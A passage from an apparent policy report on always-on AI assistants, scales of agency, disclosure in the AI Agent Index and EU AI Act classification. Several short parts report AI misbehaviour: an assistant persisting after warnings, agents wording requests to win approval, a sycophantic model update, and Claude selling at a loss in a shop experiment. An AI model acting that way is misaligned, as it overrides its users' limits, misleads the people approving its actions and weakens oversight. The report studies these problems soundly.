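Persisting after a warning in about one run in six is a high rate for an assistant with access to someone's accounts. In a separate test, Astra never completed an action that the automated reviewer had prohibited. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they support enforcing important limits with a check instead of relying on a written warning.

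The 0.84% rate of severe misalignment comes from difficult cases that OpenAI chose, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. The figure is more useful for comparing dots with Codex, where the same model had a similar, slightly higher rate. But dots also worked under a stricter arrangement, with a custom confirmation policy that their harness gave higher priority. Their persistence might therefore have raised the rate while the policy lowered it.

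OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, with its own attacker and mostly its own graders. The September results don't cover dots with ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*), or with saved-password logins, which followed in December.

### What better screens can do

Developers can fix some of the weaknesses of approval through better design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an approval card state an action's effect in plain language, mark actions that the user can't undo, and let the user edit the draft before approving it. Developers can also change when the assistant asks for approval. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end.

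Feng, Kim and colleagues go further in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), proposing that the law require certain interface features. They studied 22 agent systems and identified six designs worth regulating: visible plans and actions, controls for interrupting or taking over, watch mode, custom rules, editable memory, and a display of the sandbox and its condition. Laws already require some interface features, such as an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Requiring a control can also force changes to the underlying software. For example, a "delete this memory" button works only if the software can find and delete the memory.

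Each design has limits. A list of the assistant's reasons helps only if those reasons produced its behaviour. Watch mode can check that a window is open but not that anyone is paying attention. Feng and colleagues compare it to Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose drivers must keep their hands on the wheel but may still be inattentive. Custom rules can be ambiguous, and an agent might word its requests in ways that encourage approval.

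For an always-on assistant, the pause button is probably the most valuable of these controls, because users can press it without understanding what has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a dot at any time. But a pause can leave a task half finished. If the dot has cancelled the old internet contract but not yet signed the new one, stopping immediately leaves the user without a connection. A good pause control would show which steps are complete and which can still be reversed, and let the user choose whether to finish the task or undo those steps.

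## What kind of agency results, and how it is measured

Researchers tend to treat agency as several properties that vary separately, rather than as one property that an assistant gains all at once. For example, an assistant can run all night without supervision yet be able to do almost nothing, while another can have access to a bank account but ask before every payment.

### Four properties

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

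- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has told it which steps to take;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human intervening;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time or look a long way ahead.

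Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot also works for long periods without an operator, but it affects only the product it is making, so they consider it autonomous but do not call it an agent.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and arrived at a different set of four properties, each with a scale from 0 to 5.

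| Property | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: acting without outside direction | Does one task automatically, with direct oversight of the rest | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Does everything without oversight |
| Efficacy: power to affect its environment | Small effects in a simulated world | For example, small effects in the physical world | Extensive control of the physical world |
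| Goal complexity | Pursues a single goal directly | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Sets its own goals without limit |
| Generality: range of tasks | One task | Several fields that need different mental skills | Everything the human mind can do |

The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's impact (i) with the kind of environment it acts in (j). The value of i is 1 for constrained impact, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive. The value of j is 1 for a simulated environment, 2 for a "mediated" one, where the system can influence the world only through people, and 3 for a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores follow the formula E = i + j − 1, except that a system that can only observe always gets 0. They present the scores as a rough guide.

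These properties can vary separately in real systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo got only 1 for efficacy, because it can change only the state of a game. A Waymo driverless car scored higher than the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy (4 against 2) but lower for generality (2 against 3).

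### Autonomy as the role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy by asking what the user still does.

| Level | The user is | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | Directing the work and calling on the agent for help |
| 2 | A collaborator | Planning and working alongside the agent, with the option of taking over |
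| 3 | A consultant | Giving feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | An approver | Stepping in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | An observer | Reading the activity log, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

To show that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model, tools and request at every level. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself and asks the user only for things like a missing access key. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. Developers can therefore give an agent a little autonomy or a lot, however capable it is. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework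 (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, has adopted these five levels.

Level numbers are hard to interpret without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes another scale on which "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. The order is reversed because the names on that scale describe the AI's role rather than the user's.

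Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy, called assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, they run it again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's autonomy level corresponds to the least user involvement with which it reaches the threshold. This works well for an agent that stops whenever it needs approval. But an unreliable assistant that works all night would get a low level because it needs help to succeed, even though nobody is supervising it. A regulator would need to know both how much help an assistant needs and how much it gets.

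### Scoring configurations A to E

The scores below are for the invented assistant that deals with an internet bill, rated on both scales. They are judgements, guided by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Configuration | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, operator |
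| B: with web search | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, operator |
| C: with memory and read access to email | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1, operator |
| D: sends, buys and runs on a schedule, with approval | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4, approver |
| E: always on, with standing permissions | 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, approver |

Generality stays the same because it depends mainly on the model, which doesn't change. It is one level above ChatGPT-3.5's because models have improved a lot since 2022. Web search gives the assistant fresh information and some choice over what to search for, but these don't raise any score by a whole level. Memory raises goal complexity because the assistant can keep track of a dispute that takes weeks to settle.

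D's ability to send and buy raises its efficacy, and its schedule raises its autonomy. E's standing permissions raise autonomy further. E can complete a purchase alone within its spending limit but must ask for permission to exceed it. This fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 4, where a system acts independently in certain circumstances.

E's efficacy is hard to score because online payments don't fit any of the three environments. A payment needs no human intermediary, but it doesn't move a physical object. The score is 3 if payments count as mediated and 4 if they count as physical. A 4 seems more accurate, given the effect on someone whose money goes to the wrong company.

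Feng and colleagues' scale puts D and E on the same level because in both cases the user's main job is to approve things. The scale doesn't account for how often the user does this, even though D's user approves every email and purchase while E's might approve one a month. E stays below level 5 because its user can still give it new instructions, as the user of a dot can.

The chatbot does not become an agent at any single row. Goal complexity rises between B and C, and the user's role changes between C and D. Directness of impact, in Chan and colleagues' sense, increases most between D and E, because a person still checks everything that D sends. Even A influences the world somewhat, through the person who reads its answers.

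C adds read access to email, which gives an attacker something to steal but doesn't change any of the scores. The scales measure what an assistant can do but not what information it can reveal, so an assistant with a low agency score can still be a serious privacy risk.

### Is a scheduled prompt only automation?

One could object that D doesn't deserve its higher autonomy score. Computers have run programs at set times for decades, and nobody calls a heating timer an agent. If a user schedules the prompt "Summarise today's weather forecast" for seven every morning, the timer merely saves them from typing it.

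For that prompt, the objection is mostly right. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They describe an agent that runs constantly in the background with a calculator as its only tool. It has high autonomy because nobody supervises it, but low agency because it can do so little. A daily weather summary is similar.

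The objection is also partly right about D. If the user types "Check for a new internet bill and deal with it", the model has the same choices to make as it would if a timer had sent the prompt. Its agency comes from the vague instruction and the available tools, not the timer. But when a timer sends the prompt, no user is at the keyboard, so the model acts with the same agency and less supervision.

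The comparison with a heating timer fails once the runs depend on one another. If D records in June that the internet company has promised a discount, and checks in July whether it has arrived, the two runs are part of a plan. This is the long-term planning that Chan and colleagues associate with agency, and it requires memory as well as a schedule.

It fails more clearly when the assistant can schedule its own work. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), summarising a Wired report, OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex in August. The agent would create follow-up tasks for itself and keep working until somebody put it to sleep. A user can predict what a daily weather prompt will do, and roughly what D will do with a bill, but may not even know what tasks a persistent agent will create.

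### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied these ideas to products on the market. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and selected 30. Every product had to meet four agency criteria, based on the work of Chan, Kasirzadeh, Feng and their co-authors:

- autonomy of at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale;
- the ability to pursue a high-level goal with at least three tool calls in a row;
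- permission to change things on a computer, and a choice of tools;
- the ability to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

A product also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The index, published in February 2026, describes the products as they were on 31 December 2025. The researchers divided the products into three types and described their autonomy using Feng and colleagues' levels.

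| Type | Products | Examples | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT, Claude Code | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed |

Enterprise agents have two ranges because an employee sets up the agent step by step with the software's help, but afterwards an event such as a new email can start it with nobody involved.

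The range for chat applications mainly describes the three general assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next message. Staufer and colleagues gave others in the group higher maximum levels, putting ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Claude Code at 1 to 4. A single chat product could also range from level 1 for ordinary conversation to between 3 and 5 for "deep research", in which the assistant works on a long report. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request in a familiar chat window will lead to real actions.

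The researchers assigned these levels from public documents and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. They invited the developers to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30. The index is therefore better evidence of how companies describe their agents than of how much supervision the agents get in practice.

The AI Agent Index is also good evidence of what companies disclose. Only four of its 30 agents had their own system card, a document that covers the safety of the agent and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index's website counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", of which only four disclosed any safety evaluation of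 the agent itself. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't use unpublished results to compare agents.

A system card for the model doesn't fill this gap. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer points out that much of the behaviour that matters for safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. The tests of memory and heartbeats described earlier support this, because the same model behaved differently depending on what the software put in its input.

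Describing chat assistants as taking turns with their users was accurate at the end of 2025 but out of date within nine months. Dots keep working after the user closes the chat, and Keverenge reports that users can reach the same dot, with its context intact, through Slack or Microsoft Teams. Staufer and colleagues had considered browser agents riskier than chat assistants with web search because browser agents could run in the background, respond to events and make transactions. ChatGPT can now do all three. A dot that buys something with its user's approval is at level 4, above the usual range for chat, although the user still chats with it in the same app as before. The label "chat" therefore no longer indicates how much the product does on its own.

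Disclosure has improved in this case because OpenAI's launch-day tests of dots covered the complete product as well as the model, as Staufer and colleagues had recommended.

### Can a tool stay a tool?

Long before ChatGPT, people argued over whether AI developers could avoid the risks of agents by building only tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

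In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains that action to the user, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture even for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He expected such a tool to be far safer, because a program that only calculates and reports has no motive to deceive anyone.

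The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs for two reasons. The first is economic, because a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and the AI's part becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(h + (1 − h)/k). This factor stays below 1/h however large k becomes. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a human, a faster AI can therefore make it at most twice as fast.

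This argument applies especially to always-on assistants. Suppose one needs ten minutes to prepare a purchase, then waits eight hours for its user to wake up and approve it. A model ten times faster would save nine minutes, while standing permission to make the purchase would save eight hours.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which sources to consult and how long to think should learn more and answer better. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by limiting itself to giving answers, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern cites a dissenter, the researcher Eric Drexler, who accepts that agency has benefits but expects specialised tools to win economically.

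The history of chat assistants supports Karnofsky's account of how the technology can work. The tool loop separates calculation from action almost exactly as he described, because a tool call does nothing until the harness runs it. ChatGPT also began as a tool, and its developers extended its powers in stages. Karnofsky had suggested something similar for data collection, where developers would remove individual human checks once they had seen that the process worked.

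But the same history supports Gwern on what companies would do with the technology. Because the two steps are separate, a company can add the action as easily as leave it out, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all added it. As Gwern predicted, users also check the system less the more they use it, as shown by the approval fatigue among Claude Code's testers.

Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to judge from products. Web search supports it slightly, since an assistant that chooses its own queries can answer questions that a text-only one can't. But a dot and ChatGPT's Pro chat option have run on the same model, so comparing them would give better evidence about the harness than about whether agency makes a model more intelligent.

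Neither side's prediction has fully come true. Plain conversation remains available alongside the agents, and even dots wait for approval before many actions. Karnofsky hoped that a tool would have no reason to mislead its user, but this looks too optimistic for language models, given the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

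## The EU AI Act: classification by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by intended purpose, or what they are sold for, which scales of agency don't measure. Configurations A and E can therefore belong to the same class under the Act.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law for the Commission, says the existing definitions cover them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

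### From definition to duties

Classifying an assistant under the Act means answering five questions, and several of the answers can create duties for the same system. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Question | Part of the Act | Applies from | Answer for the internet-bill assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
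| Is it an AI system? | Article 3 | 2 February 2025 | Yes, in all five configurations |
| Does it involve a prohibited practice? | Article 5 | 2 February 2025; some new bans from 2 December 2026 | No, unless it harmfully manipulates or exploits people |
| Is it high-risk? | Article 6 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Not because of the bill, but its marketing may bring in other uses |
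| Does it interact with people or generate content? | Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with a limited exception | Yes |
| Does its model pose systemic risk? | Article 51 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The same for A to E, because they share a model |

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Content and recommendations count as outputs, so the definition covers both text-only chatbots and always-on assistants.

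Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The Service Desk considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. An always-on assistant that detected when its user felt low and urged a purchase at that moment might break these rules if significant harm was reasonably likely. The 2026 amendments added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

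An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that suggests diagnoses can qualify if its intended purpose makes it a medical device, so a phrase like OpenAI's "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" may have legal effect. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list does not include dealing with an internet bill.

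Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the Commission's guidance names both agents and chatbots as examples, and the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction. An agent that communicates only with other machines doesn't need one. The user of an assistant knows it is AI, but the employee who receives its emailed complaint about a bill may not. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the duty extends to such people. One could object that in configuration D the email is the user's own message because the user approved it. That objection is weaker for E, whose user may never have seen the email.

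The Act also places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must then evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether the Commission designates it. Autonomy affects classification under the Act most directly here, but this classification applies to the model. Much of an assistant's autonomy comes from its harness and permissions, as Feng and colleagues' example of one agent at five levels showed.

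### Which high-risk dates apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Many analyses from the spring of 2026 give the earlier dates. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation took effect on 27 July and did not suspend the existing prohibitions or the duties for general-purpose models.

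One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows the EU's harmonised standards, its system is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's researchers found that only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

### An assistant that screens job applicants

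Suppose a company sells a general assistant for "productivity". A manager at a small firm sets it to run at seven every morning. It reads the job applications that arrived overnight, ranks the candidates and sends the manager the top five.

The provider is the company that puts the assistant on the market under its own name. If it bought the model from another company, that company has separate duties as the model's provider. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Here the deployer is the firm, since the manager is acting on its behalf. The Act doesn't cover private use, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. But hiring staff for a firm is not private use, even if the manager uses a personal subscription.

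The task is on the Annex III list, which covers AI intended for recruitment, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, use almost the same case as an example. They classify a tool that gives recruiters a ranking such as "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even though the recruiters can override the ranking.

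The manager's final say therefore doesn't lower the class. In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to review its output. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. The morning schedule doesn't change the class either, but it does affect those duties, because Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the Act, then, a product's autonomy matters mainly after its purpose has made it high-risk.

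Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but hardly influence the decision. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. A system that ranks applicants by how well they suit a job is profiling them, so it cannot be exempt.

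The Commission's examples show how finely the draft divides recruitment work:

| What the system does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for an employer | High-risk |
| Searches social media and databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria | High-risk |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Listed use, but exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Listed use, but exempt |
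| Answers new employees' questions about company policies | Outside the recruitment use |
| Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside the recruitment use |

Each of these examples describes a product built for a single job, but a general assistant could do all six, for employers and candidates alike. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't let the provider avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission assesses linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. For example, one agent might extract the applicants' qualifications, another score them and a third write to the manager. The first agent would be exempt as a separate product, but not as part of this chain.

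Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can review that decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Does the stated purpose settle the matter?

Screening applicants is a high-risk task, but the assistant is high-risk only if that task is part of its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The word "productivity" doesn't refer specifically to recruitment, so on a narrow reading the provider could say that the morning task was the manager's own idea.

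The European Commission rejects this reading in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use that the disclaimer excludes. OpenAI suggests that ChatGPT Work could find people who fit a job description. This closely resembles the candidate search in the table, so it might undermine a disclaimer about recruitment.

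The answer for the small firm therefore depends on what the provider has published. If the provider has excluded no uses, the assistant is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. The provider then has the duties that apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the firm has the lighter duties of a deployer.

If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk when the firm buys it. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If the firm uses the assistant for recruitment, it could therefore have to document, test and assess the product even though it has never seen the code.

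It is unclear whether typing one instruction counts as changing the intended purpose. The Act distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the firm might argue that it misused the assistant without giving it a new purpose. An authority could reply that a task that runs every morning is an established use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

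Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must also give the firm technical documentation, explain known limitations and provide access for testing. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that this duty doesn't apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that protects the seller can therefore leave the firm with a provider's duties but no right to this help.

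The draft rule makes it harder for providers to avoid high-risk status with a single sentence in the terms of service, because it requires clear limits across all their materials. Its weakness is that it doesn't expressly require the software to refuse an excluded task. A provider could rule out recruitment on every page of its website and still offer an assistant that ranks job applicants for anyone who asks. Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of general-purpose platforms either restrict high-risk uses by technical means as well as by contract, or design for the strictest class they can foresee.

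The rule may also be too broad. Taken literally, it would make configuration A high-risk if its provider excluded no uses, because a recruiter can paste CVs into a text-only chatbot. That classification is defensible for recruitment, since a biased ranking harms applicants whether or not the software can send email. But it would impose the full set of duties on a product that most people use for other things. Most providers would probably respond by adding exclusions, which would shift responsibility to firms like the one in the example.

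The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as a clarification, but they describe it as unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intent to how people actually use an agent. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. By early December it did not appear to have published one.

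### Features added after launch

A provider assesses its system before sale, but assistants continue to gain tools and memories afterwards. The Act deals with later changes through the concept of substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines with three conditions:

- U: the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements;
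- C: the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements;
- P: the change alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The system then needs a new assessment, and anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider. This definition works poorly for a general assistant that has never been high-risk, because the assistant has had no initial conformity assessment. When ChatGPT gained the ability to send email from a chat, the more useful question was whether the feature, or the way OpenAI advertised it, added a high-risk use to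 the product's purpose.

For a high-risk system, the answer depends on the kind of change. Suppose the screening assistant passed its assessment as a tool that ranks applicants, with a person writing all the replies.

**A new tool from the provider.** The provider adds a tool that lets the assistant send rejections by itself. This is not a substantial modification if the original assessment covered the tool, with tests and safeguards. Otherwise, it probably is, because it removes a point at which a person could have caught a mistake. Nannini and colleagues similarly treat choosing from a documented set of tools as normal operation, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and assessed this behaviour. A provider therefore can't cover every future feature just by mentioning "additional tools".

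**Memory that changes behaviour.** After six months, the assistant has stored hundreds of notes about whom the manager invited to interview and now ranks applicants differently. The argument against calling this a substantial modification is that the provider planned for memory from the start, the model's weights are the same, and the Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". The argument for it is that the provider assessed an assistant with few or no notes, and the accumulated notes may have moved its behaviour outside the range that assessment covered. Nannini and colleagues regard this kind of drift as the hardest case.

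Part of the difficulty is that EU product law treats a modification as a discrete event. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, which Nannini and colleagues discuss, a software update creates a new product if it changes the original functions or performance in a way the risk assessment didn't anticipate, it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Memory drift may meet the first two conditions without any identifiable update or new supply. It seems to fit better under duties that continue throughout a product's life. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", and Article 9 requires continuous risk management. These duties could oblige a provider to correct the drift even if it never counted as a modification.

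**A plugin the user adds.** The manager connects the assistant to a service that summarises applicants' social media accounts. If the service comes from the provider's own plugin directory, the provider will struggle to claim it didn't foresee the connection. If the firm built the plugin itself, the provider has never tested it. One can argue that the provider planned for outside plugins and should have assessed their risks, but also that the firm chose to add this one, which gives the ranking a new kind of evidence and could affect accuracy and discrimination.

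The second argument is stronger for a plugin that influences the ranking than for one that only puts interviews in a calendar. But under this argument, a small firm could become the provider of a high-risk system simply because someone connected a plugin. A private user who connected the same plugin would have no duties, because the Act does not cover private users.

The Commission has set a numerical threshold for changes to models but not for changes to systems. Under its guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Adding tools, memory or plugins involves no training, so it can't cross this threshold, even if it greatly changes what the assistant does.

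### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift, whether from memory or similar sources of change, "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". They reason that the conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour, and that a provider who can't detect when an agent leaves that range can't show that it still meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, effective human oversight, logging and monitoring. The agent therefore doesn't comply.

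The word "currently" is wrong. The paper, dated 7 April 2026, describes the essential requirements as "already binding", but the rules for Annex III systems were not due to apply until August 2026, and the EU has since postponed them. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements do not keep a recruitment agent off the market, even if no one can trace its drift.

The argument will matter more from December 2027, but it applies only to high-risk systems whose drift can't be traced. It also relies on a strict reading of the requirements. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and a provider might argue that regular tests on sample accounts are enough to show that its system meets this level. Without harmonised standards, nobody can yet say how much traceability is enough.

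Nannini and colleagues also suggest that a provider could make drift traceable by saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing the agent's behaviour with its behaviour at the time of the assessment, and reassessing the agent if the difference exceeded a fixed limit. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of putting the same questions to frozen memory stores would suit this comparison.

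But saved memories create a privacy problem. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents that, as Nannini and colleagues summarise it, calls for strict limits on how long agents keep memories and for designs that let people have their data erased. If a rejected applicant has their data erased from every saved version, the provider may no longer be able to reconstruct why the assistant ranked them low.

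### Whether the existing tiers are enough

Nannini and colleagues accept that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. They regard the lack of an agent category as a deliberate choice that saves lawmakers from rewriting definitions whenever the technology changes. The Service Desk and its critics disagree about whether the duties that follow are the right ones.

Recruitment is the best example supporting the Service Desk's position. An unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job, whether an always-on assistant or a simple scoring program produces it. A law that applied only above a certain level of autonomy would not cover the simple program, while classification by purpose covers both.

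Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's duties for high-risk systems fit agents badly. They say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. They also question the accuracy requirement, because some tasks have no single right answer. An agent that distributes limited housing assistance, for example, may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They think robustness is closer to what matters, but hard to achieve.

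A 2025 report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, similarly found that the technical standards then in development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues. *Regulating AI Agents* builds on that report, Amin Oueslati co-wrote both, and he and Gardhouse work at The Future Society, so the two are not fully independent. Nannini and colleagues come from other organisations and approach the subject through product-safety law, so their agreement that the framework is under strain is more informative.

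The most serious gap concerns agents that the Act does not classify as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were small, but the Act's requirements for robustness and human oversight wouldn't apply to a similar agent with a much larger budget, because running a shop is not an Annex III use.

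Configuration E is in the same position if its provider has properly excluded the listed uses. It may pay the wrong company or cancel a contract its user needs, yet the Act's main requirements for it concern transparency. Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. Nannini and colleagues find that general product-safety law probably doesn't cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act can cover such software, but it deals with attacks and security flaws and doesn't require an agent to avoid harming people in normal operation. Data protection law applies to almost every assistant, and the Digital Services Act applies to some.

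The Commission can add uses to Annex III and reviews the list every year. But new entries have to fall within the eight existing areas, so it couldn't simply add a criterion such as "has standing permission to spend money". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks that agents pose.

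The Spanish data protection authority already uses a test based on an agent's powers. In its February guidance, it adopted a version of Meta's rule of two, which calls for human oversight of any agent that combines all three risky properties. Under that test, configuration E needs human supervision even when it only handles an internet bill.

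## Laws that define a service as a chatbot, a companion or a search engine

The Spanish test depends on what an agent can do, while rules written specifically for assistants mostly depend on how a service appears to its user or on one function it performs.

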